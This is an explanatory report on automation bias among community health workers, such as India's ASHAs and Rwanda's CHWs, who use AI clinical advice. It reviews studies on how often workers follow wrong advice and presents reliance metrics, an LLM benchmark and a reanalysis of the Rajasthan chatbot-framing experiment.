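# Automation bias among community health workers who use AI advice, and the safeguards against it

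## What is automation bias, and who are community health workers?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and medical researchers later found it among doctors and medical students who used computerised advice. Community health workers (CHWs) now face the same problem. They usually come from the community they serve, and after short training they give basic care and refer patients to clinics. Governments, charities and technology companies are offering many CHWs AI tools that answer clinical questions or suggest what to do about a patient. Some of that advice is wrong, and a CHW on a home visit often has to decide alone whether to follow it.

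*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) describes an experiment that showed 61 community health workers (CHWs) mock-up screens of chatbot exchanges. In one exchange written for the experiment, a pregnant woman in rural Rajasthan, India, wants to give birth in a health facility against her family's wishes. The CHW who visits her has little supervision and may wait a long time for an expert's advice, so she asks a chatbot on WhatsApp. The chatbot replies that another health worker at the local primary health centre met the same resistance and stopped counselling the family. The answer is plausible because it describes what a colleague did, and it spares the CHW an argument with neighbours, but it is wrong. She should keep counselling for a facility birth, because if she gives up, the woman may deliver at home. The dilemma came from field staff,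 who had seen it recur in CHWs' work.

### From cockpits to clinics

Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they rely on a machine's output instead of checking other information. The usual definition comes from *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an earlier experiment, in 1992, Mosier, a researcher who worked with NASA, and her colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist.

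These errors take two forms. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the tool advised it. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error, missing events and following wrong instructions, in a simple flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The wrong instructions caused more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

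This happened even though the experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. On average, students gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it, but the aid also produced mistakes that unaided people almost never made.

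In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) applied the cockpit definition of automation bias to medicine. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for that patient.

- Errors of omission: when the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine, students missed the problem in 77.8% of scenarios. With no warning software at all they missed it in 49.1%, and with correct warnings in 8.3%.
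- Errors of commission: when the software gave a false warning about a safe medicine, students withheld that medicine in 64.3% of scenarios. With no software they withheld a safe medicine in 7.4%.

The students had a drug reference at hand and were told to check every warning against it. They were novices in a simulation, so the percentages are weak evidence of the rate among CHWs, but the pattern closely matches the one from the flight simulator.

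Automation complacency, a related term, means failing to keep watching a system because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, presents complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. In this account, the error depends on the person, the situation and the machine together, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from pilots or doctors to CHWs.

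### Who community health workers are

India's main kind of community health worker is the Accredited Social Health Activist, or ASHA. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are over one million of them. Each serves about 1,000 people, according to *ASHABot* (2024), a study of a chatbot for these workers. An ASHA visits pregnant women, helps with checkups and deliveries, monitors newborns and advises families on immunisation, family planning and anaemia. The national training materials cover these health topics and also teach listening, negotiation and how to handle difficult conversations, because ASHAs cannot order families to do anything and much of their work is persuasion.

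ASHAs are women from the communities they serve, and most have a school education. Among the 61 in the Rajasthan experiment, 13.1% had no more than a middle school education and 18.1% had a university degree. On average, the group had worked as ASHAs for almost 15 years. Auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs), who have more clinical training, support and supervise ASHAs.

Rwanda has a smaller programme in which CHWs do more treatment. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026) gives a total of 58,000 CHWs, working in teams of four that each serve about 60 households. In Mwulire, a sector in eastern Rwanda, the health ministry credited CHWs with up to 65% of malaria screenings and up to 82% of malaria treatments over six months. The country has few health care workers for CHWs to turn to. Gates (2026), in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, puts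 the number at one per 1,000 people, against the roughly four per 1,000 that the World Health Organization recommends.

Distance makes the shortage worse. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that works with African governments on community health, describes CHWs who travel far from the nearest health centre, sometimes without electricity or a phone signal. It says they are often a family's only contact with the health system. Their supervisors cover large areas and split their time between coaching and administration.

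Studies of AI advice in low-income settings often involve Kenyan clinical officers, a different profession from community health workers. A clinical officer holds a three-year diploma and sees patients independently, so these results come from people with far more medical training than an ASHA or a Rwandan CHW.

### Three kinds of tool

"AI advice" covers software that works, and fails, in quite different ways.

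A fixed-protocol app asks the worker questions and applies written rules to the answers. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) gives the example of a rule to order a chest X-ray if the patient's temperature is at least 38.5 °C and the patient coughs up green sputum. Anyone can inspect this rule, and it refers to signs the worker can observe. The app misleads when the worker enters wrong information or the patient does not fit the rules. Last Mile Health describes a case that might cause trouble, a young patient in Ethiopia whose symptoms look like both malaria and pneumonia. If an app asked about fever, called for a malaria test and stopped at a positive result, a CHW who relied on it could treat the malaria and miss the pneumonia, an error of omission.

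An image or signal classifier learns to sort new examples by training on thousands of labelled ones, such as X-rays that experts have marked as healthy or diseased. One large use is screening for tuberculosis. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has invested $170 million in this screening over four years, including mobile clinics for Sudanese refugees in Chad, where there were no radiologists.

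Classifiers make mistakes on patients unlike those in their training data. Holm and colleagues note that software for detecting skin cancer may work less well on darker skin. Such a system may not flag these cases, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that it may keep making confident predictions of low risk while a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. It also reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine marks a case as normal. False alarms also do harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Those clinicians could have read the tracing themselves, but a CHW using an X-ray classifier generally cannot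 read the X-ray.

The most flexible of these tools is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. A worker can ask it anything. *ASHABot* describes one that answers ASHAs on WhatsApp, with health experts in the loop. The characteristic failure of LLMs is confabulation, a false statement written as fluently as the true ones. One possible error of commission, described in *Black Box Warning*, is starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal disease, a dangerous fungal infection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

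LLM answers are often good, which makes the bad ones harder to catch. The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* describes a study in which five LLMs scored higher than local doctors and nurses on about 520 clinical questions from CHWs. Experts graded single written answers, so the study did not test how CHWs would use the answers with patients.

### The scale of deployment

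In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a joint programme for primary care in Africa. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, intended to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI expects the tools to help frontline workers navigate complex guidelines and spend less time on administration. Gates's announcement also includes tools used "within communities, and in people's homes", which is where CHWs work, and promises that AI will support health workers and not replace them. According to Cullinan, Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said the country wants decision support for its CHWs, meaning software that advises a health worker about a particular patient. About 70% of the cases Rwanda's CHWs handle are malaria.

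More money has followed. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports a September plan to spend at least $1 billion over two years. About 40% is for health, which includes drug and vaccine discovery as well as decision support for frontline workers. The foundation's *AI for Equity* page also lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) invites proposals for funded evaluations of AI decision support for frontline workers.

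These are commitments, and figures for actual use are much smaller. Last Mile Health and Ethiopia's health ministry run HEP Assist, a call centre where clinical supervisors use an AI tool to advise CHWs by phone. By March 2026, more than 650 CHWs had used the service, in over 6,700 consultations. The partners now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 CHWs.

Much AI use may also happen outside official programmes. Last Mile Health cites a survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition of just over 200 CHWs in 12 countries, in which 80% said they already used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received little or no training in these tools, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override AI recommendations. The survey averaged fewer than 20 respondents per country, so the 80% is weak evidence about CHWs in general, but it suggests that some use AI tools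 without waiting for a ministry to choose one.

### Are CHWs more exposed than doctors?

Few studies have tested CHWs directly. CHWs might do worse or better than doctors when the advice is wrong, and the reasons for expecting either are hypotheses.

The most obvious reason to expect worse automation bias among CHWs is their limited medical knowledge. To catch a wrong dose, a worker needs some idea of the right one, and an ASHA with a high-school education may never have learned it. Last Mile Health cites studies in which Ethiopian CHWs managed only about a third of cases correctly. Workers who often make mistakes on their own have the most to gain from following a good tool, but they are probably also the least likely to notice a bad answer. Isolation is another reason, since a hospital doctor with doubts can ask a colleague, while a CHW on a home visit may have only the tool to consult.

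Rank could matter too. Holm and colleagues suggest that for a junior doctor in an emergency department, overruling an AI system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. CHWs rank below junior doctors, so they could feel more pressure to defer, especially if the tool carries the health ministry's name. But Wadhwa and colleagues found that advice in the health department's voice made ASHAs more careful than advice in the voice of a fellow ASHA. The evidence on workload is also mixed. Holm and colleagues list high workload and complex tasks among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias in Lyell's medical students.

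However, CHWs have local knowledge that the software and a distant doctor lack. After 15 years among the same thousand people, an ASHA may know who makes the decisions in a household and what advice the family has already refused. This should help her reject advice that won't work for a family, but it would do little to help her spot a wrong drug dose.

CHWs also follow fixed protocols on a fairly narrow range of problems. When the official training gives one correct date for a vaccination, a different date from a chatbot should stand out, unlike a subtle error in a complicated hospital case. But this protection works only if the worker remembers the protocol or looks it up. Skitka's students had gauges they knew to be accurate and Lyell's had the drug reference, but both groups still followed the wrong advice most of the time.

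## When is following AI advice a mistake?

The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the computer's wrong instructions, but on average they still gave more correct responses with the computer than without it. Accepting nearly everything a tool recommends can be sensible if the tool is good enough. Researchers therefore can't identify over-reliance or good judgement just from how often people follow advice; they also need to know whether the advice was correct.

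### Four outcomes

Each piece of advice is either correct or wrong, and the worker either follows it or rejects it. Each letter in this table stands for the number of cases of one kind.

| | Worker follows | Worker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | A: she is right | B: she misses the right answer |
| **Advice is wrong** | C: she repeats the tool's mistake | D: she avoids the tool's mistake, but may make another |

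Three measures come from these counts. Wadhwa and colleagues used the formulas for over-reliance and calibrated trust in their experiment with ASHAs.

- Over-reliance = C ÷ (C + D), the share of wrong advice that she follows.
- Under-reliance = B ÷ (A + B), the share of correct advice that she rejects.
- Calibrated trust = A ÷ (A + B) − C ÷ (C + D), the share of correct advice she follows minus the share of wrong advice she follows.

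Someone who follows all advice and someone who rejects all of it both have a calibrated trust of zero, because neither treats correct advice differently from wrong advice.

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures for appropriate reliance on AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who received AI advice and found several competing measures. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the field's methods come mostly from studies of people with no professional stake in the task.

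If a CHW already thinks a child has malaria and the tool also suggests malaria, she will appear to follow the advice even if she ignored it. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first and count only the cases where the AI disagrees. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

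Health workers who rarely follow AI advice aren't necessarily showing good judgement, as a study from Kano, Nigeria, illustrates. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health extension workers drafted care plans for 660 real patients and revised them after feedback from an LLM. These workers hold a three-year diploma, which is more training than an ASHA has. A physician then saw each patient separately and gave the actual treatment, and nobody used the LLM's feedback for patient care.

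The workers followed only 34% of the LLM's recommendations, and they barely distinguished good ones from bad. They followed 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. If the physician's plan counts as correct, their calibrated trust was about 4 percentage points. They were more discerning about prescriptions (52% versus 35%) than about laboratory tests (48% versus 45%). These numbers are approximate, since physicians also make mistakes and another LLM, GPT-5, classified the recommendations.

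One case in Kano fits none of the four outcomes. The LLM advised a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The advice was sound, and the worker acted on it, but the plan got worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a CHW follows 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, roughly like the ASHAs in the Rajasthan experiment, who followed 84.7% and 58.7%. When she rejects wrong advice, she finds the right answer herself 60% of the time. Each case has only one right answer, so she is always wrong when she rejects correct advice. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, her accuracy is:

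(0.85 × 0.90) + (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.765 + 0.036 = 80.1%

The first part is the correct advice she follows, and the second is the wrong advice she rejects and replaces with the right answer. If she had followed all the advice, she would have been right 85% of the time.

If training cut her over-reliance from 60% to 10% and changed nothing else, her accuracy would rise to 84.6%, still slightly below 85%. In 1,000 cases, she would gain 81 right answers by rejecting wrong advice but lose 85 by rejecting correct advice. Even if she rejected all wrong advice, her accuracy would reach only 85.5%.

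The same caution helps much more when the tool is worse. If the tool is right 60% of the time, the careful worker is right in 75.6% of cases, compared with 60% for a worker who always follows it.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong advice she follows | All advice she follows | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 85.5% | 80.1% |
| 85% | 10% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 78.0% | 63.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 58.0% | 75.6% |

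In two of these rows, the worker follows 78% of the AI's advice, but one is a careful worker with a good tool and the other is an over-reliant worker with a poor one. A health ministry that logged only how often CHWs accepted advice could not tell them apart.

The example also shows a contradiction that Guo and colleagues point out in the usual definitions. With the 85% tool, the over-reliant worker follows wrong advice in 90 of every 1,000 cases and rejects correct advice in 85. Over-reliance is her more common error, yet she would make fewer mistakes overall if she followed the tool more often.

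Guo and colleagues separate two kinds of loss: reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The over-reliant worker follows 855 pieces of advice in 1,000. If she followed the same number but always chose the best ones, she would be right 93.7% of the time. Nobody could choose that well, and Guo and colleagues instead use the best choice a rational person could make with the information available as their benchmark. Still, the gap between 93.7% and her actual accuracy suggests that she would gain more from learning to recognise bad advice than from a general instruction to trust the tool more or less.

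Real experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another task, identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

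Across all the experiments, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (by 0.54 standard deviations), and better than either alone when the people were better (by 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. These results are discouraging for CHWs, since the main reason to give them a tool is that it may provide knowledge they lack. However, people with AI also did better on average than people without it. That comparison may be more useful for a CHW programme, which still needs people to visit households.

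The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind this analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. They found tentative evidence that results were better with this feedback, but no study had tested its effect by randomly assigning who received it. A CHW may also get little feedback if she never hears what the clinic found after she referred a patient.

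### When some mistakes do more harm

So far every mistake has counted the same. With the 85% tool, the mistakes in 1,000 cases divide up like this:

| | Follows wrong advice | Rejects correct advice | Rejects wrong advice but still errs | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follows** | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| **Over-reliant worker** | 90 | 85 | 24 | 199 |
| **Careful worker** | 15 | 85 | 54 | 154 |

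Suppose the tool's wrong advice usually tells the CHW to keep at home a child who needs a clinic, while most other mistakes lead to a wasted journey. If each piece of wrong advice she follows counts as five units of harm and every other mistake as one, a worker who always follows the advice causes 750 units, the over-reliant worker 559 and the careful worker 214. The careful worker does far less harm than the worker who always follows, even though she makes slightly more mistakes.

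The ranking reverses for a tool whose correct advice catches serious illness and whose wrong advice mostly causes wasted journeys, because rejecting correct advice is then the more serious mistake. If that mistake counts as five units and every other mistake as one, always following the advice gives 150 units, compared with 494 for the careful worker and 539 for the over-reliant one. These weights are invented, but any programme that compares unweighted error rates is also choosing weights, because it treats a wasted journey as equal to a death. The same weights matter for deciding when a tool should hand over a case to a clinician.

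Some evidence suggests that the harmful errors of medical AI are often omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 24 AI systems on cases that primary care clinicians might send to a specialist. Applying the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A CHW may find it harder to notice a missing referral than a strange drug dose, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The test did not involve CHWs.

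Abaluck and colleagues weighted errors by harm in Kano. They asked the physicians who had treated the patients to estimate how much healthy life each patient would lose under the worker's plan, before and after the LLM's feedback. They found no clear difference in the average loss, but there was weak evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the most harmful plans, an effect that would be hard to see in a simple count of errors.

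### How good is the advice? The Rwandan benchmark

The value of following advice depends on the tool's accuracy. The Rwandan study mentioned earlier is the most relevant test of accuracy on CHWs' own questions. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 CHWs in four districts to record questions about typical patients. The CHWs spoke in Kinyarwanda and described the patient, any relevant history, what they thought was wrong and what they had done. Local nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings as inaudible, incomplete or poorly structured, which left 5,609 questions. About a fifth concerned malaria.

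Five LLMs answered the questions, as did 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses. The researchers then picked 524 questions at random and had senior doctors grade the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, agreement with medical consensus, missing information, the likelihood and extent of harm, and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors graded each answer separately and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. They could not agree on 18 questions, so the results cover 506.

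In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53, OpenAI's o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16, and Meditron-70B, a medical model, 3.99. All five scored significantly higher than the local clinicians. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, and the gap ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 depending on the criterion.

The doctors graded answers in Kinyarwanda to 105 of the 506 questions. Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still scored higher than the clinicians. A model's answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's answer and $3.80 for a nurse's.

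These results are good evidence that LLMs can write better answers to CHWs' questions than busy local clinicians do. They are much weaker evidence about patient care, for several reasons:

- **The scores are not accuracy rates.** An average of 4.5 out of 5 does not mean that 90% of answers were correct, so it cannot replace the 85% in the worked example. A high average can also conceal a few dangerous answers.
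- **The graders seemed to like long answers.** Rutunda and colleagues note that they appeared to favour the LLMs' structured and comprehensive responses. The clinicians wrote briefly and lost most ground for leaving things out. A CHW on a home visit might prefer a short answer.
- **The questions were unusually complete.** The CHWs had a day of training in how to describe a case, and nurses then removed the poor recordings. A hurried message from the field may leave out the symptom that matters.
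- **Nobody acted on the answers.** The LLMs also had no chance to ask follow-up questions.

All five models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones would probably score higher. That would not remove the other problems.

The Kano study is a reason for caution about grading from written records. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 patients judged that LLM feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points. Physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at about 4 points, which could easily have been chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, but like the doctors who graded the Rwandan answers, they had not examined the patients.

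In *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), PATH, a global health non-profit that also worked on the benchmark, announced its follow-up trial in Rwanda. In this "silent" trial, the AI does not influence patients' care. The trial can test LLMs on more realistic material, but it cannot measure automation bias, because CHWs have no advice to follow.

### Rare diseases

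A single accuracy figure is especially misleading when a disease is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains this with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test flags eight of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer. People often ignore how common a disease is when they judge such a result, a mistake psychologists call base rate neglect.

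If a CHW's tool worked like this, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. She might reasonably learn to ignore them, and then miss the real ones. But if an alarm only means a trip to the clinic, following every one could still be the right policy, even though most trips would be unnecessary.

Some danger signs are so rare in CHWs' work that a tool could miss them every time and still be right about almost every child. In *Quality of Sick Child-Care Delivered by Community Health Workers in Tanzania*, a medical professional re-examined 300 sick children whom CHWs had seen. At least one danger sign was present in 56 of them, but only one child was extremely lethargic or unconscious and none had convulsions. A tool that never warned about extreme lethargy or unconsciousness would have been right about that sign for 299 of the 300 children.

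Overall accuracy can also hide CHWs' own errors with children who have danger signs. *Testing a simplified tool and training package* reports on CHWs in the Democratic Republic of Congo who worked without AI. Those in the comparison group made the correct referral decision for 62 of 74 children (84%), but correctly referred only seven of the 14 with danger signs. A study of AI advice would need many more such children to measure over-reliance in cases where it could be fatal.

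An AI also tends to diagnose a common disease too often if its training data contain far more examples of that disease than of rarer ones, a problem known as class imbalance. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to this bias in an online experiment with 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom had little medical expertise. Participants read the symptoms of invented patients and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

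Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AI models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained on about 90% dengue cases, although the participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe. The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both gave correct advice half the time and differed only in the kind of mistakes they made.

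When participants were wrong at first and the balanced model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average, compared with only 12% for the dengue-heavy model. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the dengue-heavy model and 58% with the balanced one. They may have noticed that the dengue-heavy model diagnosed dengue too often and started ignoring its advice, even when it was right.

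The dengue-heavy model still influenced them. Its advice doubled the odds that they would answer dengue instead of a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the session went on, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice, while with the balanced model their dengue answers became less frequent. So people can distrust a tool and still adopt its errors, and a measure that only counts changes of mind after each piece of advice would not capture the change in their initial answers.

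How far this applies to CHWs is uncertain. The participants were laypeople judging artificial cases, and a tool that is wrong half the time gives people good reason to ignore it. The experiment also made a rare disease too common in the training data. A CHW's tool may more often be trained on too few examples of a rare disease, which would push her towards the familiar diagnosis she already expects.

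## How often do community health workers follow wrong AI advice?

The most direct measurement comes from the Rajasthan experiment, in which Wadhwa and colleagues showed 61 ASHAs a mix of correct and deliberately wrong chatbot answers. The ASHAs said they would follow 58.7% of the wrong answers to routine questions and 61.7% of the wrong answers to harder ones. Their responses varied widely depending on how the same advice was presented. They accepted nearly every wrong answer told as a story about a fellow ASHA, but rejected nearly every one written in the voice of the health department.

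### Four voices for the same advice

Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit that trains frontline workers to use digital tools, helped organise the fieldwork in August 2024. The researchers recruited only ASHAs who had never used an LLM chatbot. One researcher met each ASHA alone, because the quieter women in a pilot had stopped speaking up in groups. The researcher read the instructions aloud in Hindi.

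Wadhwa and colleagues prepared the mock-up WhatsApp exchanges in four versions, which differed in the chatbot's name, picture and wording. For a question about when to give BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, the versions looked like this:

| Version | Picture | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | A plain robot | Give it at birth or, if missed, up to one year of age |
| **What peers do** | A group of ASHAs | 84% of ASHAs in your block (a part of the district) give it at birth |
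| **Peer's story** | One ASHA holding a card | Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said to give it at birth |
| **Health department** | The department's emblem | Department guidelines say it must be given at birth |

The researchers made up both the statistic and Radhika. Before the main experiment, they asked five other ASHAs who the speaker seemed to be in each version. All five recognised the government, a fellow ASHA and the local ASHAs as a group.

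In one part of the session, each ASHA compared the versions two at a time and picked the one she preferred. In another, she read four exchanges, said whether she would follow the advice, and explained why. Two exchanges dealt with routine questions, such as vaccination dates and breastfeeding. The other two dealt with what the researchers called high-ambiguity situations, such as the dilemma over a facility birth. The official training guides gave a correct answer for these too, but it was hard to carry out.

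No participant judged every combination, because that would have taken 16 exchanges per person and the researchers worried that the ASHAs would get tired or guess the study's purpose. Afterwards, the researchers told each participant that some answers had been deliberately wrong and that the messages from colleagues and the health department were not real.

### The most popular version was the least safe

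Wadhwa and colleagues published their results as percentages, but the number of people behind each one can be worked out from the totals:

| Version | Routine, wrong answers followed | Routine, correct answers followed | Ambiguous, wrong answers followed | Ambiguous, correct answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
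| **What peers do** | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| **Peer's story** | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) |
| **Health department** | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| **All versions** | 37 of 63 (58.7%) | 50 of 59 (84.7%) | 37 of 60 (61.7%) | 53 of 62 (85.5%) |

With the peer's story, ASHAs followed wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so their calibrated trust was negative, at −15.0 percentage points on routine questions and −6.2 on ambiguous ones. With numbers this small, the negative values may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the ASHAs could tell good advice from bad. Calibrated trust was 81.4 points on routine questions and 81.8 on ambiguous ones with the health department version, and 26.3 and 32.4 with the neutral version.

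The official voice did not simply make ASHAs warier of all advice, which would have led them to reject more correct answers too. They rejected four of the 39 correct answers in this version and four of 25 in the neutral version. Wadhwa and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between these rates, so the extra safety came with no visible increase in under-reliance.

The health department version was also the least popular. ASHAs preferred the peer's story in 53 of its 61 comparisons, the peer statistics in 36, the neutral version in 22 and the health department version in 11. Across both kinds of question, they followed 94% of wrong answers in the peer's story, 69% in the peer statistics, 55% in the neutral version and 8% in the health department version. The more ASHAs liked a version, the more of its mistakes they accepted, so a programme that chose its chatbot by asking health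 workers which one they liked would have picked the one that misled them most often.

### Why a colleague's story went unchecked

In the interviews, ASHAs said they already take most questions to each other. One said her supervisor works at a health centre several kilometres away and she rarely has a phone signal, so she looks for another ASHA on her route. Another had typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. When she apologised, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. A third said she could ask a friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. ASHAs compared the official version of the chatbot to a training session or a government circular.

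These good reasons to like a chatbot are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. One ASHA said that on routine questions the friendly version confirmed something she did every day, so it was "just a quick yes". Another said of the official version, "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake."

On ambiguous questions, ASHAs sometimes relied on the story that came with an answer instead of their own knowledge. One wrong answer claimed that a measles-rubella vaccine missed at nine months should not be given later. The ASHA who read it was confused because she had never heard this. But the message added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she decided it might be a new rule she had not been trained on.

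Wadhwa and colleagues don't regard this as foolish, because trusting an experienced colleague is usually sensible. She often knows what a particular family will accept, which the official protocol does not cover, and she has to face her colleagues if her advice turns out badly. A chatbot that imitates a colleague's voice has neither her local knowledge nor her accountability, so the researchers hold designers responsible rather than ASHAs.

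A simpler explanation may also be that the official version helped because it made the advice easier to check, and that the formal tone mattered less. An ASHA can compare "The guidelines say you should not insist" with the rules she remembers from her training. "Another ASHA stopped counselling the family" could easily be true, and nothing in her training contradicts it. One ASHA's account fits this explanation. She said the official wording reminded her of her training, where she had learned to try even when a family seemed unlikely to change its mind. But another said the style itself made her slow down. The experiment changed the tone and the kind of claim together, so it can't separate their effects.

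### How firm are the numbers?

The highest and lowest percentages are each based on 11 to 20 wrong answers. On routine questions, ASHAs followed 18 of 20 wrong answers presented with the peer's story, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. They followed one of 11 attributed to the health department, which gives a range of almost zero to 41%. On ambiguous questions, the ranges are 79% to 100% for the peer's story and almost zero to 34% for the health department. The ranges for the two versions don't overlap on either kind of question, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between them. The exact figures are much less certain. If one more ASHA had followed the health department version's wrong advice on a routine question, its 9.1% rate would have doubled.

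The evidence that ambiguity makes over-reliance worse is weak. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the effects of the different voices intensified in ambiguous situations. But ASHAs followed 37 of 63 wrong answers to routine questions and 37 of 60 to ambiguous ones. With the peer's story, the rate rose from 90% to 100% only because two people had rejected a wrong answer to a routine question. The rate changed much only with the peer statistics, from eight of 14 to 12 of 15. The researchers report that ASHAs became worse at telling correct from wrong advice in this version (p = 0.045), but the evidence is borderline and the group was small.

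The choice of questions may have favored one version over another. The researchers assigned the five questions of each kind at random, without balancing them perfectly across the versions. The official version had only 11 wrong routine answers, so a few that were easy to spot could have lowered its score. The researchers also tried to keep everything but the voice the same, but ASHAs complained that the official messages were long and hard to read. They may have checked those answers more carefully partly because they had to read them more slowly.

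The paper also gives identical statistical results for routine and ambiguous questions, but they can only belong to the routine ones. On routine questions, the odds that ASHAs followed wrong advice were 18 to 2 for the peer's story and 10 to 8 for the neutral version. The ratio of these odds is 7.2, and its natural logarithm is 1.97, which matches the coefficient in the paper. The paper repeats 1.97 for the ambiguous questions, but ASHAs followed all 16 of the wrong peer stories there, so the odds were 16 to 0 and the calculation has no finite answer. The significance tests for the individual voices on ambiguous questions are therefore unusable as printed.

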